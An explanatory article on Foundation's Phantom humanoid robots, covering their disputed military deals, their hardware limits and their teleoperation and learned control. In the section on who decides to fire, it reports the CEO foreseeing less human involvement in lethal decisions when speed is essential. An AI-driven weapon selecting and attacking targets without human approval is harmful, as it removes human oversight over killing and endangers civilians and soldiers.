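# Foundation's plan for armed Phantom humanoid robots

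## What Foundation proposes and who is behind it

Foundation Future Industries, also called Foundation Robotics or simply Foundation, is a San Francisco startup that makes the Phantom, a humanoid robot for industrial and military work. The company wants future Phantoms to carry and fire weapons. Two news reports brought this plan to a wide audience in July 2026. The first, Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on an interview with Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak. According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which retold the interview at length, Pathak expected to begin testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year", building on what he described as pilot programmes in Ukraine.

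The second report, *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) in the Washington Post, placed Pathak among a growing group of Silicon Valley founders, investors and security experts who regard autonomous weapons as a necessary new field of military technology. Pathak saw no sense in an American company refusing to arm its robots when, as he put it, "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it." Duncan also reported the company's claims that it had tested its robots in Ukraine and held a $24 million contract with the Pentagon.

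Later reporting contradicts the Ukraine claim. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that a journalist who travelled with the team said they never crossed the border, and that Brave1, the Ukrainian government's organisation for funding and testing defence technology, confirmed that no demonstration took place. Focal News also reported that federal spending records show no $24 million contract with Foundation.

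Testing an armed robot requires much less than deploying it. A company can run a first test on a firing range by giving the robot a rifle and checking whether it can hold its aim, absorb the recoil and stop on command. To deploy it, a military must buy the robot, clear it under its own rules for new weapons, train people to use it and take it on operations. Pathak spoke to Euronews about testing, but the Politis headline referred to deployment. By 25 July, the German broadcaster ntv had published a report titled *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026), or "Eric Trump's humanoid combat robots are coming closer".

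The same slippage had happened before. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported that the company aimed to reach US front lines within 18 months. In June 2026, eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* reported a more modest goal, saying Foundation hoped to begin testing with the US military in the next 12 to 18 months, or between the middle and end of 2027. Neither Politis nor Duncan names a military that has ordered an armed Phantom.

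### The founders

Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi founded the company in 2024. Pathak's earlier company, Synapse, sold "banking as a service", software that let other firms offer bank accounts to their customers. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in 2024, and Semafor reported in April 2026 that its creditors and users were still fighting for millions of dollars. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an interview from early 2025, Pathak told Asplund that he had done graduate work in electrical engineering and had started with software only because nobody would fund the hardware company he wanted to build.

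LeBlanc is a former Marine who had worked at Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security robots, and Sethi came from the venture capital firm Tribe Capital, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. Tribe Capital led Foundation's first funding round, which raised $11 million in August 2024, according to Sacra's company profile, *Foundation*. Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, is an investor in the company and its chief strategy adviser.

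*Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Foundation bought another robotics company, Boardwalk Robotics, in 2024, and that Boardwalk has federal contracts of its own.

The founders have since fallen out. Foundation Future Industries says it dismissed LeBlanc, then its president, for cause on 25 November 2026 after an internal investigation. LeBlanc sued the company and Pathak a week later. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) reports from the court papers that LeBlanc alleges Pathak fired him in retaliation for raising concerns with the board about missed payroll and Pathak's use of company money to buy a house. No court has ruled on these allegations.

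### From factories to weapons

There are two accounts of how Foundation came to pursue armed robots. In Focal News's account, the founders first pitched their humanoid for factories and warehouses, then turned to defence during 2025. The change surprised some staff, and a former employee said it led at least two people to quit. "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said of the move into weaponry.

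Pathak gives the opposite account. He told Asplund that he started the company wanting to do only defence, because he hoped robots would one day build cities on other planets and thought the military was the best place for them to learn how. Talks with the Defense Department changed the plan. Officials first had in mind maintenance and logistics, and since factories need the same work, Foundation decided to serve both markets. Its first fleet was due to go to a car manufacturer in April and May 2025.

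The two accounts are consistent if the military was already Foundation's customer and only the weapons were new in 2025. An engineer who joined to automate warehouses could work without much discomfort on a military robot that moves crates at an air base, but less easily on one that carries a rifle. By December 2025, TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) was describing the Phantom as a machine for military use that could carry more than 20 kilograms of equipment or weapons. eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* quotes an interview in which Pathak called it the "first body in… and deadly".

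The plan still includes factories. In a December 2026 statement, Pathak described the mission of Foundation Future Industries as building "the best heavy industrial robots in the world", and the same statement introduced two new advisers on defence strategy.

### Why give a military robot a human shape

A humanoid robot is roughly the size of a person and has two arms and two legs. The case for building one is that doors, stairs, ladders, truck cabs and rifles are made to fit human bodies, so a machine with the same proportions can in principle use them without modification.

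Pathak arrived at this design after touring factories with a co-founder. He told Asplund that most of the jobs they saw needed two hands, such as lifting a car bumper and carrying it across the floor. Many jobs were also in cramped spaces, where a wheeled robot loses time turning. He said a factory has to spend 12 to 18 months rearranging its operations around conventional automation, whereas a humanoid could take the place of a worker who had left.

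The reasoning also applies to war, and is stronger there in one respect, because an army cannot rearrange the enemy's building before going in. A robot sent inside has to cope with the stairs and closed doors it finds. If it can also hold an ordinary rifle, the army does not need to develop a special weapon for it.

Pathak also argues that humanoids suit missions requiring precision, where the building and the civilians in it have to be spared. He told Euronews, in the interview that Politis summarises, that nobody would send a group of humanoids to cause mass destruction because a bomb does that more cheaply. He expects them to work alongside drones, not replace them.

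All this assumes a robot that moves and handles objects nearly as well as a soldier does. A two-legged robot is also harder to keep upright than a four-wheeled one because it must balance at every step. A purpose-built device will usually be simpler for any single fixed job, so a humanoid makes sense only if it can do many different jobs.

### The jobs Foundation has in mind

The company has named a good many such jobs, and most of them involve no shooting:

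- The Phantom would pick up supplies and move them between buildings and open ground, which Politis lists among the uses that need no weapon.
- It would scout. That includes mapping the inside of buildings and, according to Semafor, surveying enemy territory.
- It would recover equipment or casualties and inspect hazards, two roles that appear in Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.
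- It would inspect and transport weapons without using them.
- It would watch the southern border of the United States. Pathak made this proposal to Fox News Digital in August 2026, in an interview that ChinaTechNews reposted as *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026). He said that Foundation had already demonstrated the technology to officials of the Department of Homeland Security. The department replied that it had no agreements, pilots or active prime contracts with the company.
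- It would go first into defended positions. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* describes robots that breach enemy sites so that American soldiers do not have to.
- It would fire weapons itself.

Foundation plans to use the robots in the support roles first and arm them later, but it has already begun preparing for armed use. According to Humanoid.guide, the wrists of the second model, the Phantom MK-2, are meant to help it fire weapons. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* reports that the company's leaders were in active talks with administration officials about arming the robots.

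The order matters for judging the plan because dropping a crate of supplies only wastes some time, while an armed robot that misjudges what it sees may kill someone. Even if Foundation fully demonstrates that the robot can carry things, that would be little evidence that it is fit to fight.

### Who decides to fire

Arguments about armed robots turn on how much a person controls, and the usual vocabulary is simple enough.

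With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. The machine may find a target, follow it and take aim, but must then wait for that approval. One example is a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and releases every missile.

With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. How useful this veto is depends on how much time the supervisor has to use it and whether they can see enough to know that something is going wrong.

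An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A person switches it on and may limit where and for how long it operates, but does not choose the individual target. A weapon with a human on the loop can also fit this definition, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. Armed forces already own machines that nearly fit it. Duncan's example is the Close-In Weapon System, a highly automated shipboard cannon that shoots down incoming missiles.

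None of these terms describes how a robot walks. A Phantom could climb a staircase without help and still need a person's order to shoot, or an operator could steer every step of a robot whose weapon selected targets automatically. When Foundation calls its robots autonomous, it could therefore be referring to how they move or to how they use weapons.

Pathak has said that humans would keep control of lethal decisions, but he told Duncan that he foresees less human involvement when speed is essential, such as when a robot has under a minute to act and could save lives.

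### Timeline

The Phantom MK-2 is the most recent piece of the plan. It had not yet made its public debut on 14 November 2026, when Focal News described it, and Antipov (2026), in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов*, was reporting on it by 23 November, which places the unveiling within those nine days. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
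|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pathak, LeBlanc and Sethi found Foundation | Focal News |
| 2024 | Synapse files for bankruptcy | Semafor |
| 2024 | Foundation buys Boardwalk Robotics | Wilkins |
| August 2024 | Tribe Capital leads an $11 million funding round | Sacra |
| Early 2025 | Pathak says the first robots will go to a car manufacturer | Asplund |
| During 2025 | Foundation turns towards defence | Focal News |
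| February 2026 | Foundation says it has sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine (disputed) | Focal News |
| April 2026 | A Fox Business presenter announces a $24 million Pentagon contract (disputed) | Focal News |
| May 2026 | Foundation releases a video of a Phantom loading a mortar | Duncan |
| July 2026 | Pathak says weapons tests could begin in 2027 | Politis |
| 30 October 2026 | Foundation fails to pay its employees on time | Wilkins |
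| November 2026 | Foundation unveils the Phantom MK-2 | Antipov |
| 25 November 2026 | Foundation dismisses LeBlanc | Foundation Future Industries |
| 2 December 2026 | LeBlanc sues Foundation and Pathak | Focal News |

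## The Phantom's body: strength, battery, hands and falls

The Phantom exists in two versions. Foundation lists the Phantom MK-1 as 1.8 metres tall and 80 kg, with a walking speed of 1.7 metres per second and 29 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can move. The company unveiled the Phantom MK-2 on 18 November 2026, according to *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (2026). The MK-2 is slightly larger, and Foundation says it can carry about its own weight.

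According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), Foundation designed the MK-2 to address faults that field trials had exposed in the MK-1. Focal News's reporting casts doubt on whether any trial took place in Ukraine, but BBC reporters who visited the company in June 2026 described much the same weaknesses, according to Humanoid.guide. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which retells a CNBC report, also describes the MK-1 as not ready for the field.

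There is less evidence for the MK-2. Foundation has released recordings of a lifting test on a rig and of the robot working in water and dust, but Antipov points out that no independent test has confirmed that it can carry its maximum load in bad weather. Most of the MK-2 figures below are therefore the company's claims. Fall tolerance is given in g (multiples of the pull of gravity), and IP67 is a rating for sealing against dust and water.

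| Feature | MK-1 | Source | MK-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 180 cm | Foundation | 183 cm | 이 |
| Weight | 80 kg | Foundation | 88 kg | 이 |
| Payload | 20 kg and 40 kg, both listed | Foundation | 91 kg | InternetUA |
| Payload, second source | 23–27 kg | Antipov | 90 kg, held close to the body | Antipov |
| Payload, third source | 25–30 kg | Politis | About 80 kg | Politis |
| Battery | None in the robot the BBC saw | Humanoid.guide | 3 kWh | Antipov |
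| Running time | Too short for large-scale use | Militarnyi | 4–6 hours | 이 |
| Weather protection | Neither dustproof nor waterproof | Humanoid.guide | IP67 | Antipov |
| Fall tolerance | 12–15 g | Politis | Nearly 100 g | Politis |
| Getting up after a fall | Not possible | Humanoid.guide | Planned, as of June 2026 | Humanoid.guide |

### Frame and joints

*March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) describes the MK-1 as encased in black steel with a tinted visor, and *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025) calls it a "steel and plastic android". A steel casing is not the same as armour, and Foundation lists no protection against bullets or shrapnel for this model.

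Speed is a more obvious limit. The MK-1 moves at 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk, so it needs about a minute to cross 100 metres of open ground. A soldier running at 5 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds.

Each of the Phantom's powered joints has an actuator, which combines a motor and a gearbox in one housing. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque. Foundation uses a cycloidal gearbox, in which the motor turns an off-centre bearing that pushes a wavy-edged disc around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has one fewer lobe than there are pins, so each full turn of the motor rotates the disc backwards by one lobe. A disc with 30 lobes therefore turns once for every 30 turns of the motor. Several lobes press on the pins at once, which spreads the shock when a foot hits the ground.

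Foundation gives a torque of more than 160 newton-metres for the MK-1's legs, 119 for the shoulder and 20 for the wrist. One newton-metre is roughly the turning force of a 100-gram weight held a metre from the joint. Foundation also says an outside torque of less than one newton-metre can turn an actuator backwards. This helps on rough ground, because a leg that gives a little when it meets a stone is less likely to throw the robot off balance. But such a joint will not hold a load by itself, so unless a brake locks it, the motor has to draw current even while the robot stands still.

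According to Antipov, Pathak says the MK-2's joint modules are about a quarter more compact and perform more than 50 percent better. A crew can also replace a damaged module on the spot instead of sending the robot to a workshop, which may matter more in the field than the extra strength. The MK-1 has about 20 motors, according to Militarnyi, and all of them have to work. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing during a mission, the chance of losing at least one would be about 18 percent.

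Militarnyi's count is hard to reconcile with Foundation's figure of 29 degrees of freedom, unless it leaves out some of the smaller motors. Humanoid.Guide's *Phantom MK1*, a listing labeled "Not Verified", lists 19 degrees of freedom for the upper body alone, which would match Foundation's total if each leg had five.

### How much it can carry

A rifle and a good supply of ammunition weigh less than 20 kg, so even the lowest payload figure for the MK-1 would let it carry a weapon. Carrying supplies and casualties is harder. A robot that can carry 20 kg can bring up a box of water or batteries, but it cannot pick up a wounded adult. If it can carry 90 kg, it might be able to pick up someone who is not wearing much equipment.

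Foundation's own product page gives two payloads for the MK-1, 40 kg and 20 kg. *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026) describes the 40 kg as the capacity of both arms, so the lower number may be for one arm. But Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) gives 44 pounds (20 kg) as the maximum for the whole robot, weapons included, and Militarnyi also gives about 20 kg. Antipov's range of 23 to 27 kg looks like a conversion of 50 to 60 pounds. The 25 to 30 kg in Politis comes from the Euronews interview. Given these figures, it is reasonable to plan for a payload of 20 to 30 kg, but not 40 kg.

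Two of the MK-2 figures probably agree, since 200 pounds is 90.7 kg, which a writer could round to 90 or 91. The 80 kg figure predates the unveiling. It appeared in the July interview and, before that, in eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*, which gave April 2026 as the expected date for the new model.

Foundation's strength targets for the Phantom 2 have varied widely. Sacra describes a plan to raise the payload by 30 percent, from the MK-1's 20 kg to 26 kg. Militarnyi reports that Pathak promised twice the MK-1's capacity, or about 40 kg. On Fox Business he said the Phantom 2 would be the strongest humanoid robot in the world. The company then unveiled a machine that it says can carry more than four times as much as the MK-1, or over 80 kg. New actuators could explain part of the increase, but the reported gain in joint performance is far smaller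 than the claimed gain in payload.

The way the robot holds the load probably explains some of the difference. Antipov's 90 kg applies to a load close to the body. The torque on a joint is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from that joint, so holding 90 kg 25 cm in front of the shoulders requires about 110 newton-metres from each shoulder, while holding it at 60 cm, close to arm's length, requires about 265. If Pathak's improvement applies to torque, each of the MK-2's shoulders would produce about 180. On these rough figures, which ignore the weight of the arms, the robot could hold a 90 kg crate against its chest but could not hold it out to someone standing in a truck.

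### The battery

It is unclear whether every MK-1 has a battery. The BBC reported that the robot had none, so the one it was shown presumably ran from a cable. But six months earlier TechCentral.ie had reported that the batteries were in the upper torso, and Foundation's own caption to a picture of the torso mentions them. Militarnyi and InternetUA say instead that the battery runs down too soon. Foundation may have built more than one version of the MK-1, or removed the battery from the robot it showed to the BBC. It lists neither a battery capacity nor a running time for the model. A robot that runs from a cable cannot scout a building or carry supplies across a field, though it can rehearse tasks in a laboratory.

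The MK-2 has a 3-kilowatt-hour battery, which Foundation expects to last four to six hours. Batteries in current humanoids last from about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). Robert Griffin, a humanoid researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told the BBC that six hours would be "very impressive" if Foundation could deliver it.

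A 3 kWh battery supplies an average of 500 watts if it lasts six hours, or 750 watts if it lasts four. The cameras, radio and computers use some of that power. (刘 reports that Foundation plans to use processors from the chipmaker AMD in the MK-2.) If the electronics need 100 watts, the six-hour figure leaves an average of 400 watts for all the motors.

Now suppose the robot climbs stairs with a full load. The robot and load together weigh 178 kg, and lifting them one 20 cm step every second takes about 350 watts. Motors and gears also lose energy as heat. If 60 percent of the electricity became useful movement, the climb would draw about 580 watts, well over the 400 available.

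Level ground is easier because the robot does not have to lift the load up each step. It still uses energy to swing its legs, keep its balance and hold up the crate. If walking under load drew a total of 1,000 watts, the battery would be empty after three hours. A six-hour running time is therefore plausible if the robot spends much of the working day standing or walking lightly, but not if it hauls loads throughout. Antipov also reports that the running time falls at maximum load.

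A military buyer would need to know how long the robot can run under load, because the battery has to last for the return trip too. If it runs out halfway, soldiers have to abandon the 88 kg robot or retrieve it from the place they had wanted to avoid.

### Rain, dust and mud

Foundation described the MK-1's actuators as sealed and promoted them as suited to "harsh conditions in manufacturing and defense environments", but the BBC found that the complete robot was neither dustproof nor waterproof. Sealed actuators offer little protection if water can reach the wiring, cameras or computers between them.

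The IP67 rating claimed for the MK-2 would be a real improvement. The 6 means no dust gets in, and the 7 means the equipment survives half an hour under up to a metre of water. A robot that meets this standard should cope with rain and puddles. The rating does not cover high-pressure jets, freezing temperatures or wear from months of grit.

Wear is a particular problem for a humanoid because it has so many moving joints, and each needs a seal that stays tight as the joint turns. The joint modules are replaceable, but a crew that changes one in the mud has to restore the seal before the robot goes back into the rain.

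Sealing also makes cooling harder. A robot that draws 500 to 1,000 watts turns most of that power into heat, and a case that keeps water out cannot simply let air flow through. The water and dust recordings do not establish how well the MK-2 would carry 90 kg in its arms for several hours in the rain, a combination that Antipov says nobody has independently tested.

### Falling over

Any two-legged robot will sometimes fall, and more often on rubble or wet stairs. It then has to survive the impact and get up again. The BBC reported that the MK-1 could not get up by itself. That rules it out for working alone in dangerous places, because someone would have to go in and stand it up.

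A simple estimate helps interpret the reported fall tolerance. A falling object gains speed over the height of the drop and loses it over the stopping distance, so its average deceleration in g is roughly the height divided by the stopping distance. If the robot drops one metre and stops over 7 cm, perhaps because padding crushes or a limb folds, the average is about 14 g. If it hits a hard surface and stops within 1 cm, the average is about 100 g.

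The MK-1's 12 to 15 g corresponds to a one-metre fall with 7 or 8 cm of cushioning. The MK-2's figure of nearly 100 g corresponds to the same fall with little more than 1 cm, which is much closer to landing on concrete. If the claim is accurate, the MK-2 can survive many hard landings that the MK-1 could not.

The formula gives only an average, though, and the peak in a real impact can be twice as high. Politis gives no test method for either number and doesn't specify which part of the robot they apply to. When a robot topples without bending, the head, where the Phantom carries its cameras, hits hardest. It lands as fast as if it had dropped from one and a half times the robot's height. For the MK-2 that is about 2.7 metres, so a stop shorter than 2.7 cm would exceed 100 g at the head.

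Foundation told the BBC that the MK-2 would be able to recover from falls. Antipov reports that the company's engineers gave this special attention, but he describes no recording of the robot getting up. Griffin says a robot doing a soldier's job may face a harder task, such as jumping through a window without knowing what is behind it, landing on uneven ground and immediately starting to operate in an unfamiliar building.

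### Why the hands are the hardest part

LeBlanc told Campbell that the robot should wield "any kind of weapon that a human can", a remark reprinted in prorevnews' *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026). When Campbell visited in February 2026, the MK-1 was holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle. Four months later the BBC watched it handle children's blocks and reported that its hands still lacked the strength and dexterity for demanding work.

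Both accounts can be true, because holding a gun is easier than using it. To use an ordinary rifle, the robot has to pick it up by the right places, push a small safety catch and pull the trigger with one finger while the others keep a steady grip. It also has to change the magazine and sometimes clear a jam. A soldier does much of this by touch, often in the dark or while looking at something else.

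Fingers, unlike legs, have no room for large motors. Designers can put the motors in the forearm and run cables to the fingers, but the cables stretch and rub, which makes fine control harder. The fingers also have to be strong enough to hold a weapon as it recoils and sensitive enough to feel a trigger begin to move. Because they are thin and exposed, they may break in a fall that the rest of the body survives.

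A 4 kg rifle with its centre of mass 30 cm in front of the wrist exerts a torque of about 12 newton-metres on it, more than half of the MK-1 wrist's 20. Soldiers reduce this strain by supporting the barrel with the other hand and pressing the stock against the shoulder. A robot can do the same, but then both arms and the torso must move together whenever it changes its aim.

Firing adds recoil, and the robot may not be able to correct its aim during the shot. A bullet leaves a rifle barrel about a thousandth of a second after it is fired, and Foundation says only that its actuators respond in under 10 thousandths. The robot has to brace correctly before firing, then bring the weapon back onto the target without losing its balance before it fires again.

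Foundation told the BBC that it was developing more capable hands and wrists for the MK-2. Researchers in Griffin's field have not solved the general problem. Dean Fankhauser of the robotics firm Robozaps told the BBC that today's commercial humanoids can barely handle packing in a warehouse, let alone open doors reliably.

Foundation could avoid much of this by bolting a gun to the robot's arm and firing it electrically. That would probably make a first weapons test much easier, but it would give up a main advantage of the human shape, the use of ordinary rifles.

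## How the Phantom is controlled: remote operation and learned skills

A person can control the Phantom remotely, or the robot can carry out skills it has learned from examples. Foundation plans to combine the two, with a human operator stepping in when a learned skill fails. How useful the robot would be in a war therefore depends on how often it needs help and whether an operator can reach it.

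### Remote operation

In teleoperation, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and tracks the operator's head and hands. Software turns the tracked positions into commands for the robot's joints. If the operator's right hand moves 20 cm forward, the software works out which shoulder, elbow and wrist angles would move the robot's hand by the same amount, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. The operator has to calibrate the system first because arm length varies from person to person and differs from the robot's.

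The joints then carry out the commands. According to The Robot Report, each joint keeps measuring its position, current and torque, and adjusts its motor until its movement matches the command. A humanoid also has to stay upright. When it reaches out with a load, its weight shifts forward, and the operator cannot feel it starting to tip. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a separate AI model that keeps the company's humanoid, Digit, balanced while other parts of the system tell it what to do. The Phantom needs an equivalent, so it controls some of its own movement even when operated remotely.

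Jesse Orrall, a reporter for the technology site CNET, operated an MK-1 at Foundation's headquarters in 2025. In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, he describes a headset with hand tracking that made the robot mirror his movements. His video shows the robot punching, walking and falling over. Robotic Gizmos' *Phantom MK1 Humanoid Robot Teleoperated* reports that after calibration he could see tracking dots on his hands and fingers.

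Hamamoto's *Phantom on the Field* (2026) describes what appears to be the same demonstration in more detail, but it was written with the help of AI and calls Pathak "Pock". By this account, the operator double-tapped to take control and again to stop. At one point the system confused the left and right hands, and the operator had to recalibrate it. The fall happened during a test of new walking software. Pathak reportedly considered the tracking and delay good enough for controlled settings but said that hazardous ones would need more development.

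The headset tracked more finger movement than the robot could copy. In the November 2025 interview *Terminator?*, Pathak told Koetsier that the Phantom's fingers could only open and close together and could not spread. An operator could therefore make the robot grip a rifle, but not move a single finger to pull the trigger.

Delay is also a problem. If 0.3 seconds pass between an event in front of the camera and the robot's response to the operator's correction, a Phantom walking at its top speed of 1.7 metres per second will travel about half a metre, enough to miss a step.

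Pathak doesn't think a company can run a large fleet by teleoperation alone. He told Asplund that a robot working around the clock would need three operators, one per shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000. He wanted the robot to work by itself most of the time, with a person taking over when it made a mistake.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

To teach the Phantom to pick up a crate and put it on a shelf, an operator would first do the task many times by controlling the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes the same method at Telexistence, a company whose robots work in convenience stores. The method's advantage is that the recordings include real contact, such as a box slipping or a shelf getting in the way.

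Engineers then train a neural network on the recordings. The network outputs a movement for each image, and the training software compares that movement with what the operator did at the same moment, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The software repeats this over the whole set of recordings. Sixty demonstrations of 20 seconds each, recorded at 30 images a second, would give 36,000 pairs of images and movements. Most of these would be nearly identical to their neighbours, so they contain much less information than 36,000 distinct pairs would.

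When the robot runs the skill, the network takes the current camera image, outputs a short movement, and then repeats the process with a new image. Small mistakes can compound. If the hand drifts 2 cm to the left, the camera shows a view that was rare in the demonstrations, so the next movement is a little worse and the hand drifts further.

Human corrections help with this. When a person takes over and brings the hand back, the recording shows how to recover from a position that a skilled operator would never have reached. Pathak told Asplund that Foundation planned to label these interventions and train on them.

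### Language models and world models

Sources describe the Phantom's AI differently. Robotic Gizmos writes that the robot "uses a LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and Humanoid Guide also lists the MK-1 as having one. Euronews wrote about world models instead.

Pathak of Foundation told Asplund that a language model turns a request into a list of steps. Asked for something healthy to eat, it might choose an apple and list the steps for fetching it. A second system, the action model, works out how to move the hand, which the language model cannot do. Pathak thought a company could get the language part by adapting Llama, Meta's freely available model, and said Foundation was spending much more of its time on the action model.

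Foundation's *PHYSICS ENGINEERED*, a web page from 2025, describes the same division of labour and adds a deep variational Bayes filter, a kind of world model. The filter compresses the robot's sensor data into a small set of numbers that represent the situation, updates them as new data arrive, and uses them to predict what will happen and choose an action. The language model might decide which crate to fetch but would not control the legs or fingers, so it is misleading to call the MK-1 "LLM-driven".

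A world model lets a robot compare actions before trying them. AWS points out that systems which turn images directly into motor commands don't explicitly predict what happens next. If a crate is hanging half off a ledge, a purely reactive robot reaches for it in whatever way resembles its demonstrations. A robot with a world model can predict the results of pushing from the left, pulling from the front and lifting from below, and reject any action that would end with the crate on the floor. Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes a research system that makes such predictions by generating video of possible outcomes.

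The predictions are only as good as the training data, and they get worse the further ahead they go. A model trained mostly on dry earth, with little mud, may wrongly predict that a soft bank will hold 170 kg of robot and cargo.

### Cortex II and the 60 demonstrations

Foundation introduced a control system called Cortex II with the MK-2 in November 2026. Cortex II learns by watching people perform a task, so engineers do not have to program each movement. Antipov reports that Pathak claims 60 demonstrations are enough for it to learn some tasks.

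This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when Foundation promoted its predictive model partly by comparing it with learning from demonstrations, which it rated as having no adaptability. Cortex II may combine the two methods, but neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports how it works. It also matters whether "watching" means watching video of a person or learning from teleoperated demonstrations. From video of a person's hands, the system has to infer the robot's joint angles and how hard the fingers pressed, while a teleoperated demonstration includes the joint angles and, if the robot has the right sensors, the forces.

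If the claim holds up, soldiers could teach the robot a new job in an afternoon, since 60 demonstrations would take two hours at two minutes each. But the figure comes without a success rate, and "some tasks" could mean the easiest ones. The system may also have learned from a lot of other data before the 60 demonstrations.

The number also doesn't measure how much the conditions varied. Suppose the robot has to pick up three kinds of container in five kinds of light, from ground that is dry, wet, muddy or covered in snow. That makes 60 combinations, so 60 demonstrations could cover each one once. If Foundation recorded all 60 in one well-lit room with one crate, the robot might do very well there and fail at dusk with a muddy jerrycan.

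Changes in light matter more for the Phantom than for some other humanoids. According to Tomorrow's World Today, the MK-1 navigates mainly with cameras and not with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. Hamamoto reports that Foundation believes extra sensors can contradict each other and slow the robot while it resolves the conflict. Pathak also told Koetsier that the robot relies on vision to correct small errors in its joints, much as people do. Poor visibility could therefore impair its grip as well as its navigation.

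### Why long tasks fail

If a robot succeeds at each step of a task 95 percent of the time, and every step has to work, its chance of completing a ten-step task is about 60 percent (0.95^10). This is one form of compounding error, and it affects multi-step jobs such as loading a mortar, which Foundation filmed a Phantom doing in May 2026.

| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 20 steps succeed |
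|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the robot gets only one attempt at each step. If an operator notices every failure and the robot can try once more with the same 95 percent chance, the success rate rises to 99.75 percent for each step and about 97.5 percent for the ten-step task.

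Some mistakes can't be fixed by trying again, though. *Cortex 2.0*, a 2026 paper about an industrial robot system that appears to be unrelated to Foundation's despite the name, cites the irreversibility of actions as a reason to plan ahead, since one unrecovered error can disrupt a whole production workflow. A robot can pick up a box of batteries it has dropped, but picking up a casualty it has dropped on the stairs doesn't undo the harm.

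### How reliable learned skills are now

Robots have become very good at some individual tasks. Humanoid Guide reports that ACT-2, a model from Sunday Robotics, folded laundry successfully 99 percent of the time in tests. Spirit AI, a Chinese startup, reported 90 percent success on simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026). At Spirit AI's success rate, a robot would finish a job requiring ten such tasks in a row about a third of the time.

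Results are much lower on some broader tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists December 2026 scores on MolmoSpaces, a benchmark built from simulated indoor scenes. The well-known robot model π0.5 scored 20.5 percent, and a compressed version of it scored 30.8 percent. These scores are not directly comparable with the laundry result because the tasks and scoring differ, but one would expect lower scores across a wide range of unfamiliar situations than on a skill that a company has practised intensively. Working in a damaged building in a war zone would be more like the unfamiliar situations than the practised skill.

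Demonstrations can also hide how much of the work a person is doing. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, a household humanoid made by 1X, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The Phantom's record comes mostly from factories. Pathak told Koetsier that two robots were working three shifts a day at a car plant, in a small area where they could stay plugged in. Foundation later said its MK-1 robots had helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AMD teams up with Eric Trump-backed Foundation to build humanoid robots* (2026). Neither account gives a figure for how often a person had to step in, which is the number a military buyer would need most.

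### The computer inside the robot

On 23 July 2026 Foundation and AMD announced that the robots would use AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors, which combine general-purpose cores, a graphics processor and a unit for running neural networks. The processors are meant to handle vision, planning and motor control on one platform inside the robot.

Foundation is using AMD's FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to control the robot's hands. The Next Web reports that they let the company coordinate 23 degrees of freedom and process touch signals in one control loop with predictable timing. The timing matters because the fingers have to tighten at once if a rifle starts to slip, and even an occasional delay could make the robot drop it. Pathak had put the earlier hands at about 12 degrees of freedom, so the new ones should be able to move in much more varied ways.

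According to The Next Web, AMD claims 2.5 times faster inference (running a trained model) and three times faster training than Nvidia's products, but has not published the benchmarks. Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC* reports the same figures from a statement by Pathak, but there the inference figure is for "CPU inference", which runs on the general-purpose cores. Robots usually run large neural networks on graphics processors or specialised units, so this comparison may have little bearing on how fast a Phantom reacts.

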